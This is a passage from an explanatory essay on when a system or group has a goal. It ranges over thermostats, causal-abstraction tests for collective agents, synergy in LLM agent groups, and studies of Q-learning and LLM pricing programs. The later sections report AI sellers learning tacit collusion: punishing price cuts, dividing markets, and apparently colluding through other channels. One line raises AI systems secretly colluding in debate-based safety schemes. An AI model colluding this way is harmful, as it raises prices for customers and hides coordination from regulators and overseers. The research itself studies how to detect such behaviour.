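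The principle therefore helps less with goals than its name suggests. It shows that the controller contains a copy of the disturbance, but not whether the controller also stores the target. Okasha suggested that a goal needs an inner state representing the *outcome*. In the second cellar that state is the 10 on the thermostat, which the theorem doesn't cover. The third cellar as a whole fails Wonham's first assumption, because the two machines' outputs never settle. The theorem does apply if an observer records only their combined output, which settles at 10 − d like the single unit's. But she can't work out the weather from either machine's output alone.

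### When the effort counts as part of the state

A defender of the equilibrium view can object that the second and third cellars also reach attractors. A state should describe the system fully, so it should include the output u. The second cellar then has an attractor at temperature 10 and output 0, and after the weather changes it has another at temperature 10 and output −4. Fixed rules bring the cellar to each of these states, just as they bring the first cellar to 14.

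The objection is correct, except that the third cellar has an attractor only in its temperature and combined output, because the separate outputs grow forever. But the cellars still respond differently to the load change. The attractor moves in all three when the weather changes, but in the first the temperature moves by the full 4 degrees, while in the other two only the output moves. The two views differ over which interventions leave unchanged the feature of the end state that somebody has named as the goal, and adding u to the state doesn't settle that.

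Both views predict the second cellar correctly, but the goal view needs less information. Suppose new insulation changes how quickly the cellar exchanges heat, or the unit's output doubles. The equilibrium calculation then needs new equations to reach the same answer of 10, while the statement "the unit keeps the cellar at 10" gives that answer without them. The statement is also easy to refute. If the unit can chill by at most 5 degrees and the outside temperature rises to 20, the cellar goes to 15, and anyone relying on the statement has to add that the unit has limits.

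This argument leaves open whose goal it is when a group is involved. The second cellar stays at 10 because one member has 10 as its set point. The kettle shops would match this case if one program had £30 written into it, and the goal would then belong to that program. The third cellar is closer to a group goal, since the pair regulates a value that is neither machine's set point. The two machines behave like one agent through every change of weather until one breaks down, and then they behave like two agents.

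### Whether regulation is enough

Powers's followers would answer yes. The Daily Omnivore's *Perceptual Control Theory* (2012) summarizes the controlled variable as an objective index of the purpose behind an organism's actions. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* adds a condition: a stable system returns to equilibrium without effort, while a goal-directed one has to intervene actively to maintain a state that "would not be an equilibrium otherwise". The second cellar meets this condition when the outside temperature is 14 but not when it is 10, because it would then be at 10 without the unit. The unit presumably still has its aim on a mild day, so the condition has to be judged over a range of loads.

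The third cellar makes it hard to accept that regulation is enough for a group to have a goal. On a warm day it meets the regulation condition, since the temperature would be 14 rather than 10 without the two machines. But if 10 were the pair's goal, we would expect some response when the heater failed. Instead, the chiller takes the cellar to 6. Wonham himself says that the internal model principle represents only a primitive "intelligence" and leaves learning and adaptation open.

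A system can regulate without being able to find new means of doing so. Suppose an electrician reconnects the second cellar's unit the wrong way round, so that a signal to chill makes it heat. When the cellar gets too warm, the unit sends a stronger signal to chill, which warms the cellar further, until the machine reaches its limit. A unit that reversed its response whenever the error kept growing would bring the cellar back to 10. Powers's theory includes a similar process called *reorganisation*. According to Wikipedia, when a system's actions no longer reduce its error, this process changes them, apparently at random, until something works. A system with reorganisation can keep to its target after changes that would make a fixed feedback rule fail. The route-blocking protocol in the previous section tests the kettle market for this ability.

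Anticipation is a different ability, and the case for requiring it is weaker. In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow divided purposeful behaviour into behaviour that predicts and behaviour that doesn't. A cat leaps to where the mouse is about to be, while an amoeba follows the source it detects, and they counted both as purposeful. The second cellar's unit is like the amoeba, since it responds only after the temperature has risen.

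Anticipation can still help an observer find out what a regulator contains. If the load repeats in a regular pattern and the variable stays perfectly still, the internal model principle implies, under its assumptions, that the controller generates the same pattern. The observer can test this by stopping the load without warning. A controller that was generating the pattern will continue for a while, pushing the variable the opposite way until feedback corrects it. In the kettle market, the official could cut the tax every December for several years and then skip a year. If the shops had been acting in advance to hold the price steady, they would probably do so that December too, and the price would move even though the tax had not changed.

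Neither ability makes up for the lack of the other. A pair of programs that had learned the yearly pattern might hold £30 through every tax cut and still lose it permanently when the official blocked their view of each other's prices. The official should therefore test separately for each kind of intervention she plans to use. She should expect a ban to work on a pair that has held its price through every tax change, unless the pair has also shown that it can find another way to reach that price.

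## Testing whether the group behaves as one agent

The interventions described so far test one prediction at a time. The official can also compare two complete models of the kettle market, one in which each program maximises its own shop's profit and one in which a single agent sets both prices to maximise the combined profit. She fits both models to the same records, then applies an intervention not covered by those records and checks which model predicts the result better.

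She needs an intervention for which the two models predict different results. Suppose no customer will pay more than £30. As before, each shop sells eight kettles a day when the prices match, and one customer changes shops for every pound of difference. Both models can explain a price of £30. A single agent could charge no more than that, and two separate programs may each keep to it because they expect the other to respond to a price cut with its own. The official then starts taking 75% of one shop's profit in tax. A program that maximises its own profit has no reason to change its price, because the tax reduces every possible profit by the same proportion. A single agent would gain by sending customers to the untaxed shop. If it cuts the untaxed shop's price to £28 and leaves the other at £30, the combined profit after tax rises from £160 to £164. A fall to about £28 at the untaxed shop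 would therefore favour the single-agent model, and no change would favour the model of separate agents.

### Recognising a single agent

The test for groups builds on earlier work about single systems. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price probably would change its price.

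In their main example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenter alters the ice so that the mouse usually slips to the side it didn't choose, and gives it enough trials to learn this, the mouse should start going left.

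The mouse's choice and position in one trial are *object-level variables*. The *mechanism variables* are the rules that produce them, such as how slippery the ice is, how often the cheese is on the right, and the mouse's own policy. A push, such as moving the mouse once, changes an object-level variable and gives the mouse no chance to adapt. A load change, such as permanently altering the ice, changes a mechanism variable.

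Kenton and colleagues look for the agents in an unfamiliar system by holding all but two mechanisms fixed, varying one of the two and checking whether the other responds. They also cut a variable off from its effects to test whether the response is for the sake of some outcome. They prove that the procedure finds the right agents and objectives under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, which is a lot to assume about a pricing program.

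Whether something counts as an agent under this definition also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, a program that has finished training usually isn't an agent, but the training process is.

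MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the definition that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise into a score for how much better than chance the supposed objective predicts behaviour. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. A random guess gives each choice a probability of one half, which has a natural logarithm of −0.69. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants the cheese but makes mistakes has an average log probability of −0.50. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

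### From many agents to one

Jørgensen and colleagues extend this approach to groups, which they describe with a *causal game*, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs in which arrows show what affects what. As with the mouse, each variable has a mechanism, and the mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. Because policies can depend on one another, they look for mutually consistent settings of all the mechanisms. If every agent plays its best response, these settings are the game's Nash equilibria.

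A policy counts as an agent with a given objective if it is a rational response to that objective in every context, where a context is a setting of all the other mechanisms. "Rational" usually means a best response, but the framework allows other rules.

Even the rock would be an agent by this definition if its objective were constant, because every action would then be equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if there are two contexts in which it would act differently on the same observations. The rock is trivial because it does the same thing whatever the pipe is like.

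Requiring behaviour to change with the context excludes things that never respond, but not things that respond pointlessly. Suppose a program raised its price whenever the other shop redesigned its website. Its behaviour changes with the context, and every price is best under a constant objective, so it would pass unless the observer also required an objective under which some prices are worse than others.

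Jørgensen and colleagues use *causal abstraction* to move from many agents to one. The low-level model contains every member of the group. The high-level model is smaller and may contain one decision-maker in place of several. A translation maps the members' actions to the group's action, and interventions on the members to interventions on the group. The high-level model is a valid abstraction if intervening on the members, letting them settle and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and solving the high-level model. This must hold for every intervention that has a translation, and also when nobody intervenes. In a *strong* abstraction, every possible change to the high-level model also corresponds to some change in the low-level one.

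Members of a group can share an objective and still fail the test, because the result also depends on how they reason. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a game with the same payoffs as the one between the two ordering programs. The programs can stay with the old message format when a single agent would choose the new one, so the game and single-agent models have different solutions and the pair isn't a collective agent. If each program instead assumed that the other would then respond to its choice, both would pick the new format and the pair would qualify.

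The framework's solutions are equilibria, so it leaves out the process of learning. Jørgensen and colleagues note that it doesn't capture learners whose strategies keep cycling, which would exclude players like those in Shapley's game.

### The actor and the critic again

The actor and critic described earlier pass the test. Suppose a robot can leave by door 1 or door 2, and either door can lead to the left or the right room. Door 1 leads to the right room 30% of the time, and door 2 does so 80% of the time. The chance of a reward is 20% in the left room and 90% in the right. The critic predicts a reward of 0.41 for door 1 and 0.76 for door 2, and the actor chooses door 2.

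When the rewards of the two rooms are swapped and both parts adapt, the critic's predictions become 0.69 and 0.34, and the actor switches to door 1. A single agent that wanted the reward would have chosen the same door as the actor both before and after the swap. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models match for every setting of the doors and the rewards, so the high-level model can leave out the critic.

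This settles a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues had discussed. One natural diagram treats the critic as the only agent, which leads to the plainly wrong conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence where the robot goes. Kenton and colleagues showed that the pair contains two agents and suggested a simpler diagram with a single agent, but didn't prove that this diagram legitimately describes the pair.

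The proof covers only interventions that the high-level model can represent. If an engineer freezes the critic's predictions at 0.41 and 0.76 before swapping the rewards, the actor keeps choosing door 2 and earns 0.34 on average, when it could have earned 0.69. The single-agent model has no critic, so it cannot represent this intervention. The pair behaves as one agent when its surroundings change, but as two when someone alters one of its parts.

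### Groups whose members never respond

An observer can sometimes rule out a collective agent without an experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues call a mechanism *independent* if it stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are. They prove that a group isn't a non-trivial agent if all the mechanisms behind its action are independent, the high-level model is a strong abstraction, and that model's description of what the group observes doesn't merge situations that the low-level model distinguishes. The members then follow the same rules in every context, so the group responds to each observation in the same way in every context, whereas a non-trivial agent's responses must differ between at least two contexts.

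The condition about merging matters because a coarse description can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose two shops always charge £11 plus half of whatever a third shop charges, so they charge £23.50 when its price is £25 and £24 when its price is £26. An observer who records both of the third shop's prices as "under £27" will see the pair's average price rise when the third shop uses the £26 price more often. She may conclude that the pair has changed its policy, although both shops still follow the same rule.

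The result helps the official if she knows that nothing can alter either program's rule. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that a similar proof could help show that AI systems aren't secretly working together in safety schemes that rely on them arguing against each other. But the result doesn't apply to programs that keep learning, because their rules change in response to what happens around them.

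### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested the approach on a simulated world of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If a country pollutes by q and the whole world by Q, a citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

The values of a, b and d differ between citizens. The intervention lowers each citizen's a, the taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. Jørgensen and colleagues then compute the Nash equilibrium among the citizens and treat it as the truth.

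The high-level model has five agents, one per country. Each has a utility of the same form, with its own A, B and D, and the countries are at a Nash equilibrium with one another, where

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

Each outcome gives one such equation per country, but there are two unknowns, A/B and D/B. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore assume that the interventions change only A/B. To estimate D/B for a country, they leave its own citizens unchanged, intervene ten times on everyone else, and measure how the country's pollution varies with the world's. They then train a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict each country's A/B from a list of changes to the citizens, and test it on 500 more.

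The baseline always predicts the equilibrium that would have occurred without intervention. The errors below are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

| How a country decides | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG (Vickrey–Clarke–Groves): payments give citizens a reason to report their true preferences, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
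| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator: one citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The model was almost certain to fit well under VCG, because adding up citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form. Each country therefore maximises a utility of the kind the model assumes, and the small remaining error comes from the fitting. Median voting is a better test because the middle voter's choice need not look like the choice of one consistent agent, though it nearly did in this simulation.

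The failure under a random dictator is harder to interpret. The network receives the list of interventions but not the identity of the dictators, so it can't predict who will be drawn. That probably accounts for most of both errors. In any single draw, each country behaves exactly like an agent because it does whatever suits its dictator, but that objective belongs to one citizen and lasts only until the next draw.

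Under all three rules, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium before and after every intervention. The same 1,000 citizens take part each time, and the rules differ only in how a country turns their preferences into a decision. So a group whose members are at equilibrium may or may not behave as a collective agent, and the official can't use a proof that £30 is a Nash equilibrium as an argument against the goal view.

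The 95.0% figure is relative to a forecast of no effect. A model of the separate citizens would have had no error, because the simulation is itself such a model. The experiment supports the claim that five objectives can stand in for 1,000, which is useful when finding the citizens' equilibrium takes a lot of computation or nobody can observe their reasoning. Even then, the network needs data on how each intervention affects every citizen. The experiment doesn't test the stronger part of the goal view, because nobody blocked the vote to see whether a country would find another way to reach its preferred level.

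### Synergy in groups of language models

Researchers can look for signs of a unified group without specifying an objective. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent names a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know how many others there are, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react alike, the total jumps in steps of ten and overshoots, so the group usually needs members who react differently.

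Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first contained only the instructions. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, a job and a personality. The third kept the personas and told the agents to think about what the others might guess.

His tests look for *synergy*, which is information that several things provide together and none provides alone. A staircase light with a switch at each end is an example. The position of one switch doesn't tell you whether the light is on, but the positions of both do. He used three measures:

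- how much two agents' current guesses jointly reveal about their next guesses, beyond what either reveals alone
- how much better the group's current error predicts its next error than the members' separate guesses do, added together
- how much three agents' guesses reveal about the group's next error, and whether that is more than the best pair reveals

Any such measure can come out positive by chance in a short game, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round destroys lasting roles, and shuffling blocks of rounds destroys links over time. The shuffled data partly serves the purpose of a separate-agents model, because it shows how large the measures get without the coordination he was looking for.

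On the measure that uses the group's error, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone would produce. However, a test that combined all the groups was highly significant, as was a test of the typical value after correction for bias. On the measure for pairs of agents, about 32% of groups were individually significant. The prompts differed most clearly on the three-agent measure, where agents' guesses carried reliable information about the group's next error only when the prompt told them to think about others. Even then, three agents' guesses gave no more information than the best pair's. Personas made the agents' behaviour more distinct, and thinking about others made it more distinct still. The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

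Some results depended on the choice of analysis. The main analysis sorts guesses into two categories. When Riedl used three categories and corrected for steady trends, pairs showed synergy under the two simpler prompts but not under the prompt about others. The pattern reversed when he instead compared the groups with simulated agents that each search independently, which he regards as the stricter test. Larger models from three other developers gave broadly similar results, though not on every measure, and a small Llama model mostly failed at the game. Riedl lists as limitations that he tested only one task and that some measures apply only to pairs.

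Even a clear result would leave the official's question open. The staircase switches have perfect synergy but no goal, and Riedl points out that such structure arises in simple systems. His agents also shared a goal, since every prompt told them to help the group reach the number. The study can therefore show that members work in a linked way towards a goal they each hold, but not that the group has a goal none of them holds. Riedl also describes the prompt about others as moving groups into a "deep basin of attraction". He infers this from how predictable the groups became, as the experiment didn't disturb a game in progress to see whether the group recovered.

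### How the comparison can mislead

A flexible enough objective will fit any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic program gets the highest possible score if the objective can refer to the program's own actions, because "do exactly this" predicts them perfectly. They avoid this by scoring objectives over other variables, such as where the program ends up, but one of their experiments shows that this doesn't solve the whole problem. They widened a target area on a small grid from one square to four and measured programs that reached it optimally. The score for the real objective fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score for the best-fitting objective stayed high, because the programs always headed for the nearest target squares. An observer who inferred the objective from the best fit would have reported a narrower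 goal than the real one.

An observer who chooses the objective after seeing the result can sometimes make a single agent match a group of separate ones. Suppose five identical countries each have the utility q − q² − 0.1Q², where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total. Acting separately, each pollutes by 1/3. A single world agent that maximised the sum of the five utilities would choose 1/7 for each, so that model fails. But if the observer counts the harm from total pollution once instead of five times, her world agent chooses exactly 1/3, and it still matches the five countries after any change in their taste for pollution. This adjusted objective is a potential function, like the one for road traffic. Experiments that change the countries' taste for pollution can't distinguish this world agent from five separate countries, so the observer has to commit to an objective before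 she sees the result.

With too few interventions, quite different models can all fit the data. The voting experiment needed an extra assumption because its data alone couldn't distinguish A/B from D/B. The interventions also need to be varied. The 500 test cases came from the same distribution as the training cases, and each lowered a citizen's taste for pollution by at most 0.1, when tastes ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. The results don't show whether the countries would still behave as agents if one of them left or if citizens came to care more about total pollution. MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn that their score applies only to the situations the system actually meets. Two nearly identical programs can score very differently if one early move takes them into different surroundings.

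The last danger is choosing the group after seeing the data. A town with 50 shops has 1,225 pairs of shops. Even if every program acts alone, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 61 pairs as single agents. Choosing the pair whose prices move together most closely, then testing it on the same records, almost guarantees a positive result. The official can use old records to pick a pair and an objective, write both down, and then impose the tax on one shop's profit as a new experiment. She should also test larger groups that contain the pair, because a wholesaler that sets terms for both shops could produce the same pattern, and neither of her two models would include the wholesaler.

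## Pricing algorithms that settle on high prices

The kettle shops are invented, but economists have simulated very similar markets and intervened in them in many ways. Most of these experiments start from the market that Calvano and colleagues built in 2020.

### The simulated market

Two firms each sell one product that costs 1 to make. Customers buy one of the two products or neither, depending on the prices. In the one-day Nash equilibrium both firms charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92. Each firm's program picks one of 15 prices, which run from just below 1.47 to just above 1.92.

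Both programs use *Q-learning*, a standard method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each row stands for the pair of prices the firms charged in the last period, and each column for a price the program could charge now. That makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The cell Q(s, p) estimates the total future profit from charging p after the pair of prices s. After every period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

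new Q(s, p) = (1 − α)·Q(s, p) + α·(π + δ·the highest Q in row s′)

Here π is the profit the program has just earned and s′ is the new pair of prices. The *discount factor* δ is 0.95, so profit in each period counts 95% as much as profit in the period before. The learning rate α is 0.15 in the main experiment. If a cell held 2,400, the latest profit was 128, and the highest estimate in the new row was 2,500, the cell would rise to about 2,415.

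In each period, a program either charges the price with the highest estimate in its row or picks a price at random. In the main experiment, it picks at random nearly all the time at first, 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, and 2% of the time after a million. Neither program refers to the other firm's profit, and the two can communicate only through prices.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions in each setting. They counted a session as settled once neither program's preferred price in any row of its table had changed for 100,000 periods, and nearly all sessions settled. This took 850,000 periods in a typical setting, or over 2,300 years if prices changed once a day. Profits ended between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the settings. In the main experiment, they ended 85% of the way, with about 64% of sessions ending at constant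 prices and the rest in cycles, mostly of two periods.

In two other experiments, collusion should have been impossible or pointless. Programs that could not remember past prices made only modest gains. When δ was 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future profits, profits rose only 16% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding, because the programs could not choose the exact competitive price. These results suggest that the high prices depend on programs that can detect a price cut and give enough weight to the profits that follow it.

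### The forced price cut

Once a pair had settled, Calvano and colleagues made one program charge, for a single period, the price that would earn it the most in that period. This is a push in the sense used earlier. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both then returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this response made the forced cut unprofitable. When both programs had settled at 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 almost regardless of the size of the forced cut.

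When the experimenters forced a small price cut, both programs then set prices below the imposed one. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain as a stable system returning to its resting state. Milnor's example of a point on a circle is a counterexample to the second claim, because a tiny push there produces a disproportionately large movement without any punishment.

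In 92% of sessions, the two algorithms reached the same long-run prices from all 225 possible pairs of starting prices.

### Threats, gaps in learning and coupling

Many economists, following Joseph Harrington, reserve the word "collusion" for schemes that reward a firm for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting. Others apply the word to any price above the competitive level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that some of them do so because they think the price harms customers, not the method behind it. The two groups can agree on every price in a simulation and still disagree about whether the programs colluded, because only the first group's definition depends on what keeps the prices up. There are three main possible explanations for the high prices.

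The first is a threat. Suppose each kettle program charges £30 if both shops charged the same price the day before, and £26 otherwise. With the £14 cost and the slow-moving customers described earlier, each shop earns £128 a day at £30. A shop that cuts to £26 on its own earns £144 that day. The next day both charge £26 and earn £96 each, so the cut loses the shop £16 over the two days. Provided that each program gives tomorrow's profit nearly as much weight as today's, no other departure from the rule increases a shop's total profit either, and £30 is a Nash equilibrium of the game played over many days.

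The second candidate is incomplete learning, as in the trading programs that stopped making a move and so never corrected their mistakenly low estimate of its value. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied programs that optimize only for the current day. When these programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, prices fell to the competitive level, according to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026). Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the programs Asker and colleagues studied explore mechanically, and that programs which explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

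The third is coupling, in which the programs' trials and errors become correlated. For example, two shops' kettle programs might each keep one estimate per price and ignore what the other shop does. If they happen to change price at about the same time, each records £128 on days at £30 and £96 on days at £26, so £30 appears to earn £32 more. Neither records the £144 that a cut made alone would bring. Banchio and Mantegazza call a mechanism of this kind spontaneous coupling. Hansen, Misra and Pai obtained high prices from simple programs that have no means of punishing a competitor. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning programs keep prices high without punishment, and others under which they punish a cut by reverting to the competitive price for good. High prices alone therefore can't identify the cause.

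### An audit of the forced cut

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rebuilt the 2020 market, trained 1,024 pairs of programs, and then switched learning off to examine the finished tables. They repeated the forced price cut and reproduced the published result. The other program's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006.

They then ran further tests on the same pairs. The last column of the table gives a more cautious assessment than theirs. The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

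| Test | Result | Could threats produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Force one price up instead of down | The other program cuts its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, and the same kind of return follows | Yes. The £30 and £26 rule does this |
| Start from every possible pair of prices | 914 pairs have a single attractor that all 225 starts reach | Yes. The same rule leads to £30 from any start |
| Swap partners between pairs | The price index falls from 0.669 to 0.134 | Yes, if each pair has learned its own rule |
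| Play an opponent that keeps its price high until the first cut, then charges the competitive price forever | 1,577 of 2,048 programs undercut it within four periods | Possibly, if its high price was not the one the program had learned to keep |
| Calculate the best long-run plan against the partner's fixed table | It earns 17.5% more than the program's own play, on average | No. If threats made the high price each program's best plan, there would be nothing to gain |

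Lopes de Moraes and De Losso regard the single attractor as the pivotal result, because a pair of algorithms with only one attractor will return to it after any disturbance. A forced price cut therefore can't show whether threats sustain the high price. But the single attractor isn't evidence against threats, since the kettle rule also has only one attractor and threats alone sustain it.

The last test is stronger evidence. The program is forced to cut its price for one period and then goes back to its old table, which lost money in 92% of the audited pairs. A program that could plan its price for every later period, knowing how its partner would react, would do better by leaving the high price. Both programs were playing a best reply in only one pair out of 1,024. So the partner's reaction is enough to deter a one-period cut, but neither program finds the better plan, apparently because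 their learning is incomplete.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 result that about half the sessions reached a Nash equilibrium, with an average loss of only 0.2% from imperfect play. From their reading of the procedure, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered single steps away from the settled prices. The length of training may also account for some of the difference. They stopped training after two million periods, and when they trained five pairs to the original standard, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show whether longer training would reduce the gain further.

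They also filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and applied the same forced cut. Prices returned exactly to their earlier levels in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained pairs, and took about 14 periods to do so instead of 5. Untrained tables, which have no purpose, therefore usually pass the forced-cut test.

### How easily it happens outside the simulation

The most obvious obstacle is the number of periods the programs need to settle. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise well before then, and that firms could train their programs offline. But offline training doesn't transfer well. When the researchers gave settled programs new partners and let them keep learning, profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Profits then recovered to somewhat below 85%, in less than a tenth of the time the original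 learning took.

Changes to the market also affect profits. Profits rose 64% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level with three firms, 56% with four, and less than 60% when one firm entered and left at random. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso fixed training at two million periods and found that the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues let the programs train until they settled and still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. Adding more possible prices may therefore mostly slow learning.

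There is less evidence from real markets than from simulations. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27% of companies selling repricing software report that their algorithms learn on their own. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing. This fits the simulations, but nobody outside the firms can inspect the stations' software or force it to cut prices.

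### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, avoided the long training by having GPT-4 set each firm's price in nearly the same market. In each of 300 periods, each model saw the recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes to itself for the next period, and chose a price. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. One version of the instructions repeated the importance of profit, while the other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more.

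Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions. They were higher under the first, which brought profits close to the monopoly level. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, still above the competitive level, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

The models' notes show something about the mechanism that a Q-table doesn't. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. So the notes do affect the price, which is roughly what Okasha asked of an inner state that represents a goal. But these notes represent a fear of how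 the other firm will react, which is the belief that sustains a threat equilibrium. Only 221 of 88,419 sentences expressed a wish to avoid a price war.

When a competitor had cut its price by 1, a model tended to charge about 0.10 less in the next period under the first version of the instructions and 0.02 less under the second. Fish and colleagues treat this as consistent with reward and punishment. They inferred these responses from the prices the models chose in ordinary play, without forcing a cut.

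Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether the result holds when the sellers differ. Their sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and the instructions made some patient and others concerned only with immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient model and one short-sighted model | 10% |
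| Two models, one with less access to its competitor's past prices | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers pushed prices down, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Prices were higher with three sellers than with two but took longer to converge, and five sellers never kept prices high for long within the experiment. Keppo and colleagues say their experiments do not identify how the models come to collude. The table therefore helps an official predict which markets to worry about, but not what would happen after a ban.

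### What a return to the old price shows

A price that climbs back after a forced cut therefore gives the official only weak evidence of a joint aim, since threats, incomplete learning and even random tables can all produce the return. The speed of the return and the loss to the program that cut its price show that training has shaped the pair, but not that the pair is trying to get back to £30.

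Some of the other experiments bear more directly on the goal view. In the 2020 sessions, different pairs reached different prices. The most specific common target one could name in advance is "well above the competitive price", and even then a single session shows only that its pair is one of many that end there.

Calvano and colleagues also varied the firms' costs, which comes close to the test proposed earlier of taxing one shop. A single agent maximising combined profit would move sales to the lower-cost producer, but the programs settled on prices that gave the less efficient firm more than its share of the extra profit. With costs of 1 and 0.25, the profit gain fell from 85% to 71%, partly for this reason. Modelling the programs as a single agent with that objective therefore predicts the wrong prices. A different objective named in advance, such as a more even split, might have predicted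 them better. The programs learned from scratch under the new costs, so the experiment doesn't show how a pair that had already settled would react to a change.

The best evidence for the goal view would be a pair of programs that passed the route-blocking test described earlier. None of the studies described here ran the full test, though several ran parts of it. Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices from the start, and the high prices mostly disappeared. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained programs whose only input was their own last price, and those kept prices high even with unfamiliar partners. Together, these experiments supply the control that the test needs, because they show that seeing the competitor's price matters to some programs and that prices can stay high without it. The missing step is to take a pair that has already settled while seeing each other's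 prices, hide those prices, and let the programs keep learning.

The experiment that gives programs new partners and lets them keep learning comes closest to showing that high prices are a goal of the group, since high prices return after each program loses its partner. But each program returns to high prices the same way it first reached them, by updating the same kind of table from the same information. We would also expect a program that learned to set high prices with one partner to do so with the next.

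Language models are better candidates for the full test because they can use information and actions that no designer listed. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models used other ways of communicating to collude. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that models which chose how much of several goods to sell divided the market between them. Two models barred from watching prices might turn to either method. But the models in both experiments could use these methods from the start, so neither experiment shows models switching to a method because another had failed.

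The test looks practical. Fish and colleagues could rewind a simulated market to any period and change one thing, and Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could subpoena pricing programs and run them in a replica of the market.

### Agreement and parallel conduct

Even a clear result would not settle the official's legal case. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms and "concerted practices", which require some coordination. A shop that independently matches a competitor's price has not agreed to anything, so parallel prices alone do not normally break either rule. Calvano and colleagues therefore warn that a policy aimed at explicit agreements would miss collusion learned without communication.

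The legal question is about the firms, while the question of goals is about the programs, so the answers can differ. Two programs could find a way around every ban even if their owners had never been in contact, or drop to £22 at the first obstacle even if their owners had agreed on £30. Evidence of how information passes between the firms is therefore more useful to the official here than a forced price cut. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, as Keppo and colleagues describe it, targeted information-sharing as a means of coordination. For the kettle shops, she would first check whether both programs get their data from the same supplier, and what each owner knew about the other's use of it.

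## Conversations and conventions among language models

Some conversations between language models end the same way again and again. These models only talk to each other, so they have no price or profit to settle at, unlike models that sell kettles and affect one another through prices.

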